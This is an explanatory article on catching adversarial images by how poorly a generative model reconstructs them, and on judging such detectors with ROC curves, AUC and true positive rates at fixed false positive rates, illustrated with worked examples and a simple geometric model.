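# Detecting adversarial images by generative reconstruction error, and measuring the detector with ROC curves

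## Adversarial images, generative models and the reconstruction test

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to notice. One family of defences tries to catch such images with a generative model, a neural network trained on a large set of ordinary images to produce new ones like them. The defender uses the model to rebuild each incoming image and measures how much the copy differs from the original. If the model was trained only on clean images, it should copy a clean image closely and an attacked one less closely. The question is whether this difference can reveal an attack, and whether it still can when the attacker knows about the test.

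*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) detected adversarial images by the reconstruction error of autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced the autoencoder with a search through the images that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce. Later papers used diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used one to clean attacked images, and *DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) used one both to clean and to detect them.

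### What the attacker changes

A clean image is a list x of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the classifier receives x + δ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the shortest δ that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in range. They also compared these perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero, because their direction was chosen to cause errors.

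The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel, and epsilon (ε) is the cap that an attack puts on it. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Reconstruction error is measured in L2, while several of the best-known attacks cap the L∞ norm, so it helps to convert. An attack that changes all n pixels by ε has an L2 norm of ε√n. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, √n is 28, so an ε of 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4 (less in practice, since a black pixel cannot get any darker).

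Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why an attacker can change a classifier's output so much under a small cap on the change to each pixel. A linear classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker shifts every pixel by the cap, ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays fixed.

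Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this to neural networks. It computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the classifier's loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point, takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and pulls the image back whenever it goes past the cap. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on single images and reached nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

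*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that treats the classifier as linear around the image, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation δ plus a weighted penalty for failing to fool the classifier, and searches for the smallest weight that still produces the wrong label.

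FGSM and PGD limit the size of a perturbation but do not minimize it, whereas DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for small perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that DeepFool's changes were about five times smaller than FGSM's. On handwritten digits, with the easiest wrong label as the target, Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L2 length of 1.36 for their own attack and 2.11 for DeepFool. A detector works with squared lengths, which widens the gap between attacks. A length of 1.36 squares to about 1.9, while the 8.4 of a full FGSM step at ε = 0.3 squares to about 71. The size of the perturbation also depends on the attack's settings, and Meng notes that Carlini-Wagner often makes larger changes when its confidence setting is high.

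Not every attack succeeds. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one network with FGSM at ε = 0.25, it mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, so roughly a tenth failed to fool it. Only the attacked images that fool the network are called adversarial examples. The distinction matters for detection because Samangouei and colleagues, for example, scored their detector on the FGSM version of every test image, whether or not it had fooled a classifier.

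Most of the experiments use small pictures from four collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced a drop-in replacement with the same number of pictures in the same format, but of clothing. SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 of 60,000 colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object. An ε that is reasonable for one collection can be too large for another. Goodfellow and colleagues justified an ε as high as 0.25 on MNIST because its pixels are close to being either ink or no ink. Samangouei and colleagues concede that ε = 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST makes the clothes hard to recognise even for a person.

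### Three ways to rebuild an image

All reconstruction methods depend on a conjecture about where images lie in the space of possible pixel values. Hardly any of the possible lists of 784 pixel values look like a digit. Meng adopts the common view that the lists that look like digits form a manifold, a thin surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If so, an attacked image probably lies slightly off the surface, and a model that can only produce points on the surface cannot copy that image exactly.

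An autoencoder copies an image in a single pass. An encoder turns the image into an internal representation, a decoder turns that back into an image, and training adjusts both to make the output match the input on clean data. This is fast, but it fits the picture of a surface least closely, since nothing forces the output to be the nearest clean-looking image, or even a clean-looking image at all. One of the two MNIST autoencoders in MagNet has hidden layers that hold more numbers than the image. Such a network could in principle copy almost anything, so experiments are needed to establish that it copies clean digits better than attacked ones.

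A GAN has no encoder. Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image, and it learns to do so in competition with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. To reconstruct a given image x, the defender has to look for the code whose output comes closest:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² over z

The range of G is the set of all images it can produce, and the solution is the image in that range nearest to x. No formula gives this image, so Samangouei and colleagues search for it by gradient descent. They start from a random z, compute how the squared distance to x would change if each number in z changed, and adjust z to reduce the distance, repeating this step L times. Because the distance has many local minima, they run the descent from R random starting points. Their usual setting of L = 200 and R = 10 requires 2,000 gradient steps for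 one small image.

They support the method with a theorem showing that if the networks have enough capacity and training converges, the expected distance from a real image to the nearest point of the range shrinks to zero. The theorem applies only to clean images and to the true nearest point, which gradient descent may miss. A detector also needs attacked images to stay farther away, which they describe as an intuitive expectation.

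A diffusion model pairs a process that adds random noise to an image in many small steps with a network that removes it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* presents DiffPure, which adds enough noise to the suspect image to drown out the perturbation and then denoises the result. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) both explain that too much noise destroys the image's content, while too little leaves some of the attack in place. *LightPure* (2024) reports that 7.5% to 15% of the full schedule of noising steps is enough, depending on the dataset. The noise also raises the alarm scores of clean images, because any detail it destroys adds to their reconstruction error.

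Silva and colleagues instead keep Defense-GAN's search but replace its generator with a diffusion model. They denoise pure random noise into an image, compare that image with the suspect one, and adjust the starting noise by gradient descent to bring the two closer. They use the suspect image only as a target, whereas DiffPure adds noise to the suspect image itself and then denoises it, so traces of the attack can survive if the noise doesn't cover them. Both procedures are slow because a diffusion model's computation grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, as *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) notes.

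### From a distance to an alarm

Let x now stand for whatever image arrives, clean or attacked, and let z* be the best code that the search found. The test is:

flag x as an attack if ‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

For an autoencoder or DiffPure, the model's output replaces G(z*). Some authors sum the squared differences over the pixels and others average them. If all the images have the same size, this choice only rescales θ.

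Meng runs the detector on held-out clean images and sets the threshold θ so that the share of false alarms stays below a chosen limit. This requires no attack images, which is useful because a detector trained on one kind of attack often does badly on another. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector that counts suspicious internal features instead of measuring reconstruction error. The paper also sets the threshold at a quantile of the clean scores, such as the score that 2% of clean images exceed. It presents this as a guarantee on false alarms, but the 2% rate holds for the images used to set the threshold, and for new images only to the extent that they resemble those. Raising θ reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, and an ROC curve shows this trade-off across all values of θ.

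Summing the error over the whole image can also hide an attack confined to a small area. *AutoDetect* (2025) looks for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that cover part of a scene. It divides the error map into equal areas, averages the error in each, and scores the image by the highest average. MagNet handles a milder form of the problem by running two detectors. One uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute differences, and the other uses the L2 norm, which gives more weight to large errors in a few pixels.

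In all of these versions, the score measures how badly the model copied the image, which can be high because the image was attacked or because it is an unusual but genuine photograph. Related detectors have had the same problem with false alarms. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried to flag attacked images by how unstably several deepfake detectors responded to small modifications of the input, and found that genuine photographs saved as low-quality JPEG files set off a false alarm almost every time. Detectors of AI-generated images interpret reconstruction error in the opposite way. In the method that *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) builds on, a diffusion model copies generated images faithfully and real ones poorly, so a small error suggests that the image is generated.

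### Detection and purification

The defender can also classify the reconstruction G(z*) instead of the input, hoping that reconstruction has removed the perturbation. This method, called purification, does not flag adversarial inputs.

Either detection or purification can easily succeed where the other fails. A faint perturbation may leave the error well under θ, so the detector misses it, yet vanish in the reconstruction. A heavy one may push the error above θ while the reconstruction shows the wrong digit. For this reason, Meng built MagNet with a detector for images far from the manifold and a "reformer" for those close to it.

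This makes the results harder to interpret. MagNet counts a decision on an adversarial example as correct if the system either rejects it or labels it correctly, so its headline accuracy combines the effects of the detector and the reformer. Samangouei and colleagues give tables of classification accuracy after purification and cover detection in one short subsection, while Silva and colleagues cover detection in a few sentences and a figure. *NADD* (2026), a recent diffusion purifier, uses robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly after cleaning. None of these accuracy figures can be converted into a detection rate.

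### What the attacker knows

A detector may fail against attackers who know about it, even if it catches those who don't. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the trained detector's parameters, and can try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. An attack designed with any knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack.

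The more common terms black-box, gray-box and white-box are less dependable, because authors define them differently. Meng's black-box attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence except the defence's parameters. In *Defense-GAN*, the black-box attacker does not know the classifier either, and has to train a substitute network and craft attacks on it that may also work on the classifier. The white-box attacker in *Defense-GAN* knows both the classifier and the defence's network and, in the strongest variant, even the random starting points of the search.

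Meng doubts that any defence can hold against an attacker who knows everything about it. A classifier combined with a detector and a reformer is itself a classifier, and it has adversarial examples of its own unless it agrees with human judgement everywhere. MagNet therefore keeps many different autoencoders and picks one at random, so that an attacker who knows the design still cannot tell which one is in use. Samangouei and colleagues rely on the search itself, because an attacker who wants gradients has to compute them through all L steps. They tested that argument by measuring classification accuracy. Their detection curves come from FGSM attacks made on a substitute network by an attacker who had seen neither the classifier nor the detector.

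## How reconstruction errors become an ROC curve

The detection curves in *Defense-GAN* are receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. ROC analysis began in electrical engineering as a way to detect enemy objects on battlefields and soon spread to medical tests (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024, *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*). For a reconstruction detector, the analysis takes the reconstruction errors of some clean images and some attacked ones, and shows how well each possible threshold separates the two groups.

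### A curve drawn by hand

Suppose five clean images have errors of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and five attacked images have errors of 5, 7, 8, 10 and 12. The detector flags every image whose error is above the threshold θ. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images it flags. Medical researchers call the TPR "sensitivity" and 1 − FPR "specificity".

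At θ = 6.5, the detector catches four of the five attacks (7, 8, 10 and 12) and raises one false alarm (9). With a threshold just above 9, it raises no false alarms but catches only 10 and 12. With a threshold of 4.5, it catches all five attacks but raises two false alarms. No threshold lets it catch every attack without a false alarm, because the two lists overlap.

| Threshold θ | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
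| 12 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to just under 12 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 9 to just under 10 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 8 to just under 9 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 7 to just under 8 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 to just under 7 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 5 to just under 6 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 to just under 5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 3 to just under 4 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 2 to just under 3 | 1 | 4/5 |
| under 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots these pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where θ is so high that the detector flags nothing. As θ falls, the curve rises by a fifth each time θ passes the error of an attacked image, and moves right by a fifth each time it passes that of a clean one. The resulting staircase ends at the top right, where the detector flags everything. A perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. A detector that flags images at random flags the same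 share of attacked and clean images, so its curve follows the diagonal.

If a clean and an attacked image have the same error, the threshold θ passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) explains that a defender can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the curve by choosing at random between the two thresholds.

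### The area as a ranking probability

The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) summarizes the staircase in one number. The staircase in the example has five columns, each 1/5 wide, for the clean images with errors of 9, 6, 4, 3 and 2, from left to right. Each column's height is the share of attacked images with a larger error than that clean image, so the heights are 2/5, 4/5, 1, 1 and 1. The area is therefore 1/5 × 4.2 = 0.84.

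The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. Five clean and five attacked images make 25 pairs, and the attacked image has the larger error in 21 of them, which gives the same AUC of 21/25 = 0.84. In the four exceptions, an attacked image with error 5 is paired with a clean image with error 6, and attacked images with errors 5, 7 and 8 are each paired with a clean image with error 9.

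Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. Their worked example uses scans from 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, which one reader rated on a five-point scale of suspicion. They compared every abnormal scan with every normal one and scored each pair 1 if the abnormal scan had the higher rating, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The average over all 2,958 pairs was 0.893, which equals the area under the ROC curve when its points are joined by straight lines. Statisticians already knew this average as the Wilcoxon statistic. The equality holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. In machine learning, the usual reference for this interpretation is Tom Fawcett's *An introduction to ROC analysis* (2006).

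The AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so an AUC of 0.84 doesn't mean that the detector catches 84% of attacks or that 84% of its alarms are right. A single image's reconstruction error isn't a probability, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, warns against reading it as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

An AUC of 0.5 means that the score ranks pairs no better than chance. Clean and attacked images can still have different errors, as Dowd and colleagues point out. Suppose the clean errors are 5 and 6, and the attacked errors are 3 and 9. The attacked error is higher in two of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. But a detector that flagged both unusually low and unusually high errors would separate the two groups perfectly.

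An AUC below 0.5 means that attacked images tend to have smaller reconstruction errors than clean ones. Flagging low errors instead of high ones would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, but the defender would have to know in advance that attacks lower the error, and the reversed detector would miss attacks that raise it.

A reversed ranking can happen when an autoencoder copies unfamiliar images too well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes the worst case, in which the network perfectly copies an input far from all its training data, so the input looks no more abnormal than any of that data. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) gives an example of an autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros that copied some other digits with less error than at least 48% of new zeros. Each of those digits outranks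 at most 52% of the zeros, so a test set whose only anomalies were such digits would have an AUC of at most 0.52. These digits were not attacked, but an attacked image that the model copies well would lower the AUC in the same way.

### Which changes to the score matter

Summing the squared error, averaging it, or taking its square root to get a Euclidean distance all give the same ROC curve. Let φ be any strictly increasing function, so that a larger input always gives a larger output. An error e is above θ exactly when φ(e) is above φ(θ), so the transformed score and threshold flag the same images as before. In the hand-drawn example, the square roots of the clean errors are about 1.41, 1.73, 2, 2.45 and 3, and those of the attacked errors are 2.24, 2.65, 2.83, 3.16 and 3.46. The threshold of 6.5 becomes 2.55, which again flags four attacked images and one clean image. *Receiver operating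 characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists among the key properties of ROC curves that they depend only on the order of the scores.

The function has to be the same for every image. Dividing the summed error by the number of pixels, for example, can reorder images of different sizes. Replacing squared differences with absolute ones can also change the order. Suppose one reconstruction is wrong by 0.8 in a single pixel, and another by 0.1 in each of twenty pixels. The squared errors sum to 0.64 and 0.20, but the absolute errors sum to 0.8 and 2.0, so the first image is more suspicious by squared error and the second by absolute error. MagNet's L1 and L2 detectors can therefore have different curves, but taking the square root of the summed squared error doesn't change the curve.

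The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it also discards the size of the gap between clean and attacked scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) make this criticism in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, a paper on detecting images of a kind that a model never saw in training. An AUC of 1 guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the test images perfectly. If all the clean errors are below 9, the AUC is 1 whether the attacked errors begin just above 9.01 or at 900. With the narrower gap, a slight shift in the errors of new images would cause mistakes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose plotting the FPR and the share of missed images against the threshold, then averaging the two areas. A wide gap improves this measure, but it requires scores between 0 and 1 and, unlike the AUC, changes when the scores are rescaled.

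### Why early detection papers avoided accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all images, clean and attacked, that the detector judges correctly. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports AUROC instead, because accuracy depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms. In the example with ten images, thresholds of 6.5 and 4.5 both give an accuracy of 80%. At 6.5 the detector misses one attack and raises one false alarm, while at 4.5 it misses none and raises two. A user who cares mainly about missed attacks would prefer 4.5. One detector tested in the paper compared digits with their reconstructions and had an AUROC of 0.962, which summarises how well it ranked the images without depending on any one threshold.

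A companion paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), gives another reason. If one class is far more common than the other, a detector can reach high accuracy by always guessing the common class. If one image in a hundred is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Its AUC is only 0.5, because it gives every image the same score and every pair is a tie.

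*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* makes a similar criticism, that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful or useless. On a test set that is half clean and half attacked, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has an accuracy of 60%. A detector that catches every attack but also flags 80% of the clean images has the same accuracy. The first could run in front of a real classifier, but the second would reject most legitimate input.

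### The normal model

A formula for the curve shows how far apart the clean and attacked errors must lie to reach a given performance. The standard model assumes that both sets of errors follow normal distributions. Let D be the gap between the two means, s0 the standard deviation of the clean errors and s1 that of the attacked ones. If one picks an attacked and a clean image at random and subtracts the clean error from the attacked one, the difference is also normal, with mean D and variance s0² + s1². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

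AUC = Φ(D / √(s0² + s1²))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) contains this short proof, and Gneiting and Vogel give an equivalent formula. The ten errors in the example form two groups, with means of 4.8 and 8.4 and standard deviations of about 2.8 and 2.7. The formula therefore gives Φ(0.93), or about 0.82, which is close to the 0.84 found by counting pairs.

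The same model predicts the TPR at any chosen FPR. A normal variable is more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so an FPR of 1% requires a threshold 2.326 × s0 above the mean clean error. The share of attacked images above that threshold is

TPR at 1% FPR = Φ((D − 2.326 × s0) / s1)

If both groups have the same spread s, this simplifies to Φ(D/s − 2.326). For an FPR of 5%, 1.645 replaces 2.326.

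| D/s | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

A detector can have an AUC close to 1 without catching most attacks at a low false positive rate. If the reconstruction errors of clean and adversarial images have equal spreads, a detector that catches half of all attacks at a 1% false positive rate has an AUC of 0.95.

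The AUC can be even less informative about low false alarm rates when clean and attacked errors have unequal spreads. With an AUC of 0.92, a detector's TPR at 1% FPR is 37% if the spreads are equal. It rises to 66% if the attacked errors are twice as spread out as the clean ones, because many attacked images have very large errors. It falls to 7% if the clean errors are twice as spread out, because the threshold has to be above nearly all the clean errors, including some large ones.

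In the last case, the largest errors come mostly from clean images, so the highest score isn't the most suspicious. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the probability of an attack never falls as the score rises if and only if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. Under the normal model, the curve is concave only if the spreads are equal.

Squared errors cannot be negative, so they can't be exactly normal. The normal model's formulas for the curve and the AUC still hold if some increasing transformation, such as the logarithm, makes both sets of errors normal, because the curve depends only on the order of the errors. D, s0 and s1 then refer to the transformed errors. Dowd and colleagues also work through exponential distributions, which allow only positive values and have a long right tail. If the mean attacked error is four times the mean clean error, the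 exponential model gives an AUC of 0.8 and a TPR of 32% at 1% FPR. A normal model with equal spreads and the same AUC gives a TPR of only 13% at the same FPR. The AUC alone therefore doesn't determine how many attacks a detector will catch at a low false alarm rate.

### Measures at a single threshold

A defender who can tolerate only a certain rate of false alarms can read the TPR at that FPR off the curve. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed the TPR at a fixed FPR as an index in its own right, along with the FPR at a fixed TPR. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* recommends that papers on detection report at least the TPR at 1% FPR, and preferably the whole curve. Measuring the TPR at 1% FPR takes many clean images, because with only five, the FPR can change only in steps of 20%.

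Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report a case in which a detector had a high AUC but performed poorly at a particular threshold. They tested ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar images, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. ODIN's AUC was 0.90, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, it missed 51% of the house numbers.

Readers have to check which class a paper treats as positive. Most work on attacks counts attacked images as positive, but *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, counts ordinary images as positive. Its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. With attacked images as the positive class, the same quantity would be 1 minus the TPR at 5% FPR. The AUC is the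 same for either choice of positive class, provided the sign of the score is reversed when the classes are swapped, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

The TPR also ignores whether an attack worked. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* that a detector doesn't need to catch attacked images that fail to fool the classifier. They propose the undetected rate:

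undetected rate = (attacked images that fool the classifier and have an error of θ or less) / (all attack attempts)

In the example with ten images and θ = 6.5, the detector misses only the attacked image with an error of 5. The TPR is therefore 4/5, and the undetected rate is 1/5 if that image fools the classifier and 0 if it doesn't. The undetected rate cannot exceed 1 − TPR, and the two are equal when every missed attack fools the classifier. The undetected rate depends on both the classifier and the detector, so a defender can lower it by making the classifier harder to fool, without improving the detector.

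Qin and colleagues set the threshold θ to give an FPR of 5% on clean validation images. They also plot the undetected rate against the FPR for all thresholds. Unlike an ROC curve, this curve falls as the FPR rises, and a lower curve is better. At an FPR of 1, the detector flags every image, so the undetected rate is 0. The undetected rate increases as θ rises. When θ is too high for the detector to flag any image, the undetected rate equals the share of attacks that fool the classifier.

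## Theory: what geometry predicts about the error of an attacked image

The normal model predicts an ROC curve from the average gap between clean and attacked errors and the spread of each group. Geometry can be used to estimate the gap and explain why it can shrink, vanish or change sign. The simplest case is a generator with a flat range.

### A flat range

Suppose the range is a linear subspace with k dimensions, like a plane through the origin in ordinary space. The nearest image in the range to x is then Px, where P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. What remains, (I − P)x, is at right angles to the subspace, and its squared length is the reconstruction error. For an attacked image x + δ, multiplying out the square gives

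‖(I − P)(x + δ)‖² = ‖(I − P)x‖² + 2 (I − P)x · (I − P)δ + ‖(I − P)δ‖²

Here ‖(I − P)x‖² is the clean image's error, and ‖(I − P)δ‖² is the squared length of the part of the attack that lies outside the range. The cross term is positive if the attack pushes the image further from the range in the direction it already deviated, and negative if the attack pushes it back toward the range. The part of the attack inside the range, Pδ, does not appear in the formula because the generator reproduces it exactly.

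Take an image of 784 pixels, a range with k = 100 dimensions, and a perturbation with no preferred direction. On average, 684/784 of its squared length, or about 87%, falls outside the range, and the cross term averages zero. A full FGSM step has ‖δ‖² = 784ε², so

expected added error = (684/784) × 784ε² = 684ε²

The table puts these values into the normal model, with an assumed spread of 5 in both groups.

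| ε | Expected added error | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.15 | 15.4 | 0.985 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 61.6 | 1.00 | 100% |

These figures come from a model, not an experiment. They show that detection can improve steeply with ε because the added error grows with ε². They also depend heavily on the assumed spread. At ε = 0.1 and an FPR of 1%, a spread of 2 would give a TPR of 86%, and a spread of 10 would give 5%.

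This detector is much worse at catching an attack that minimises its perturbation. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean perturbation length of 1.36 for their attack on handwritten digits. A perturbation of that length adds only about 1.6 to the error. With a spread of 5, the AUC is 0.59 and the TPR at 1% FPR is 2%, which is hardly better than flagging images at random.

The cross term makes the attacked errors slightly more variable than the clean ones. If the pixel changes have random signs, the cross term's standard deviation is 2ε times the clean image's distance from the range. For a clean image with an error of 4, and therefore a distance of 2, this standard deviation is 1.2 at ε = 0.3. That is small compared with a spread of 5, so treating the two spreads as equal is a reasonable approximation here.

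### Pixels that cannot move

The calculation lets every pixel change by the full ε, but an attack cannot lower a pixel already at 0 or raise one already at 1. This matters a great deal on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) treats every MNIST pixel as exactly 0 or 1.

With such pixels and random signs, about half of the changes have no effect. This halves the squared length of the perturbation, and also the expected added error if the remaining changes still have no preferred direction. At ε = 0.1 the added error falls from 6.8 to 3.4, which lowers the AUC from 0.83 to 0.69 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 17% to 5%. At ε = 0.15 the AUC falls from 0.985 to 0.86 and the TPR from 77% to 22%. At ε = 0.3 the added error is still about 31, and the model predicts almost perfect detection.

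The remaining changes have a preferred direction because they can only raise pixels at 0 and lower pixels at 1, which reduces the contrast of the digit. A linear subspace contains a fainter copy of every image in it, so the generator can reproduce part of this change, which may reduce the gap further.

### Which way real attacks point

Real attacks follow the classifier's gradient, so their direction is not random. Because a well-trained classifier has a low loss on nearly all clean images, the loss hardly changes along the surface they lie on. The gradient is perpendicular to any direction in which the loss stays constant, so it should point away from the surface.

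In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) prove this for a loss that is exactly constant on the surface around the image. They also tested it on artificial pictures of the letters A to J. They made each picture by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating a letter from one of 1,000 fonts, so they knew the surface exactly. They attacked the pictures with a form of PGD at ε = 0.3 and then searched for the nearest picture on the surface. The search almost always led back to the original picture, and the distance to the surface was about the same as the length of the perturbation. Nearly all of the perturbation therefore counted towards the error, compared with the 87% expected for a random direction.

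This experiment was much easier than detection. The original pictures lay exactly on the surface, so their error was zero, and Stutz and colleagues gave the search the correct letter and font. They had no exact surface for handwritten characters, so they approximated one with a flat patch through the clean image and 50 neighbouring images. Attacks again moved images almost at right angles to the surface. They note that their distance measurements cannot be used for detection, because a detector does not have the clean image.

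### Natural variation between images

Because the detector receives only x + δ, it cannot subtract the error of the clean image x. An attack might raise the error of a neatly written digit from 3 to 10, while an oddly written clean digit has an error of 12. The detector could therefore rank many attacked images below clean ones even if every attack raised the error of its own image.

The error is harder to predict when the range is curved, but one bound holds for a range of any shape. Moving an image by δ changes its distance to the range by at most ‖δ‖. If the clean image is at distance d from the range, the attacked image's error is at most (d + ‖δ‖)², and at least (d − ‖δ‖)² when ‖δ‖ is smaller than d.

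Bora and colleagues searched the outputs of a variational autoencoder, whose decoder turned 20 numbers into a digit, for the closest match to each clean test digit. The mean squared error was 0.005 per pixel, or about 3.9 summed over the image. A digit with this error is about 2 (the square root of 3.9) away from its closest match. After an attack of length 1.36, its summed error could be anywhere from 0.4 to 11, depending on the direction of the attack.

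Natural variation can be a bigger problem for photographs. The same paper reports a mean error of 0.020 per pixel for a GAN trained on celebrity faces, with values scaled from −1 to 1. If that is an average over all 12,288 colour values in an image, the total is about 61 per image on the scale from 0 to 1. An attack with ε = 0.03 and no preferred direction would add only about 11. If the errors in both groups had a spread of about 12, a fifth of the clean mean, the normal model would give an AUC of 0.74 and a TPR of 8% at 1% FPR.

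### Search error as noise in the score

The calculations so far assume that the defender finds the nearest image in the range. Gradient descent may stop short of it, so the score has two parts:

score = squared distance to the nearest image in the range + excess error left by the search

The excess is never negative, so a low score proves that the range contains an image at least that close. A high score may only mean that the search missed a closer image. The 3.9 measured for MNIST is likewise an upper limit on the mean squared distance between those digits and the range.

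No general guarantee rules out a large excess. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) shows that finding the code behind an image is NP-hard for generators with several layers of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can solve every such case.

Hand and Voroninski (2017) prove a more encouraging result in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, for generators with random weights and layers that grow sufficiently from one to the next. With high probability, the squared error has no local minima outside small neighbourhoods of the right code and of one negative multiple of it. However, a defender's generator has trained weights, and the theorem concerns images that lie exactly in the generator's range, which real photographs generally do not. *On the Fine-Grained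 Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) notes that provable methods exist only for restrictive cases, under assumptions that are hard to check in practice.

There is also direct evidence that gradient descent can be improved on. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) introduces a search algorithm, Latent-Pursuit, that reconstructed clean images from trained GANs better than gradient descent did. According to *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019), finding a good code typically takes hundreds or thousands of gradient steps and several restarts. Bora and colleagues used 1,000 steps from each of 10 starting points on MNIST, five times as many steps as Defense-GAN usually uses.

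The excess makes detection worse because it varies between images. If it were the same for every image, it would shift all the scores equally and leave the ROC curve unchanged. Suppose that it has the same mean in both groups, is independent of the squared distance, and has a standard deviation of 10. At ε = 0.15 the average gap is still 15.4, but the standard deviation of the scores rises from 5 to √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2. The AUC falls from 0.985 to 0.83, and the TPR at 1% FPR falls from 77% to 17%. Reducing ε from 0.15 to 0.1 would weaken detection as much as poor searching does here.

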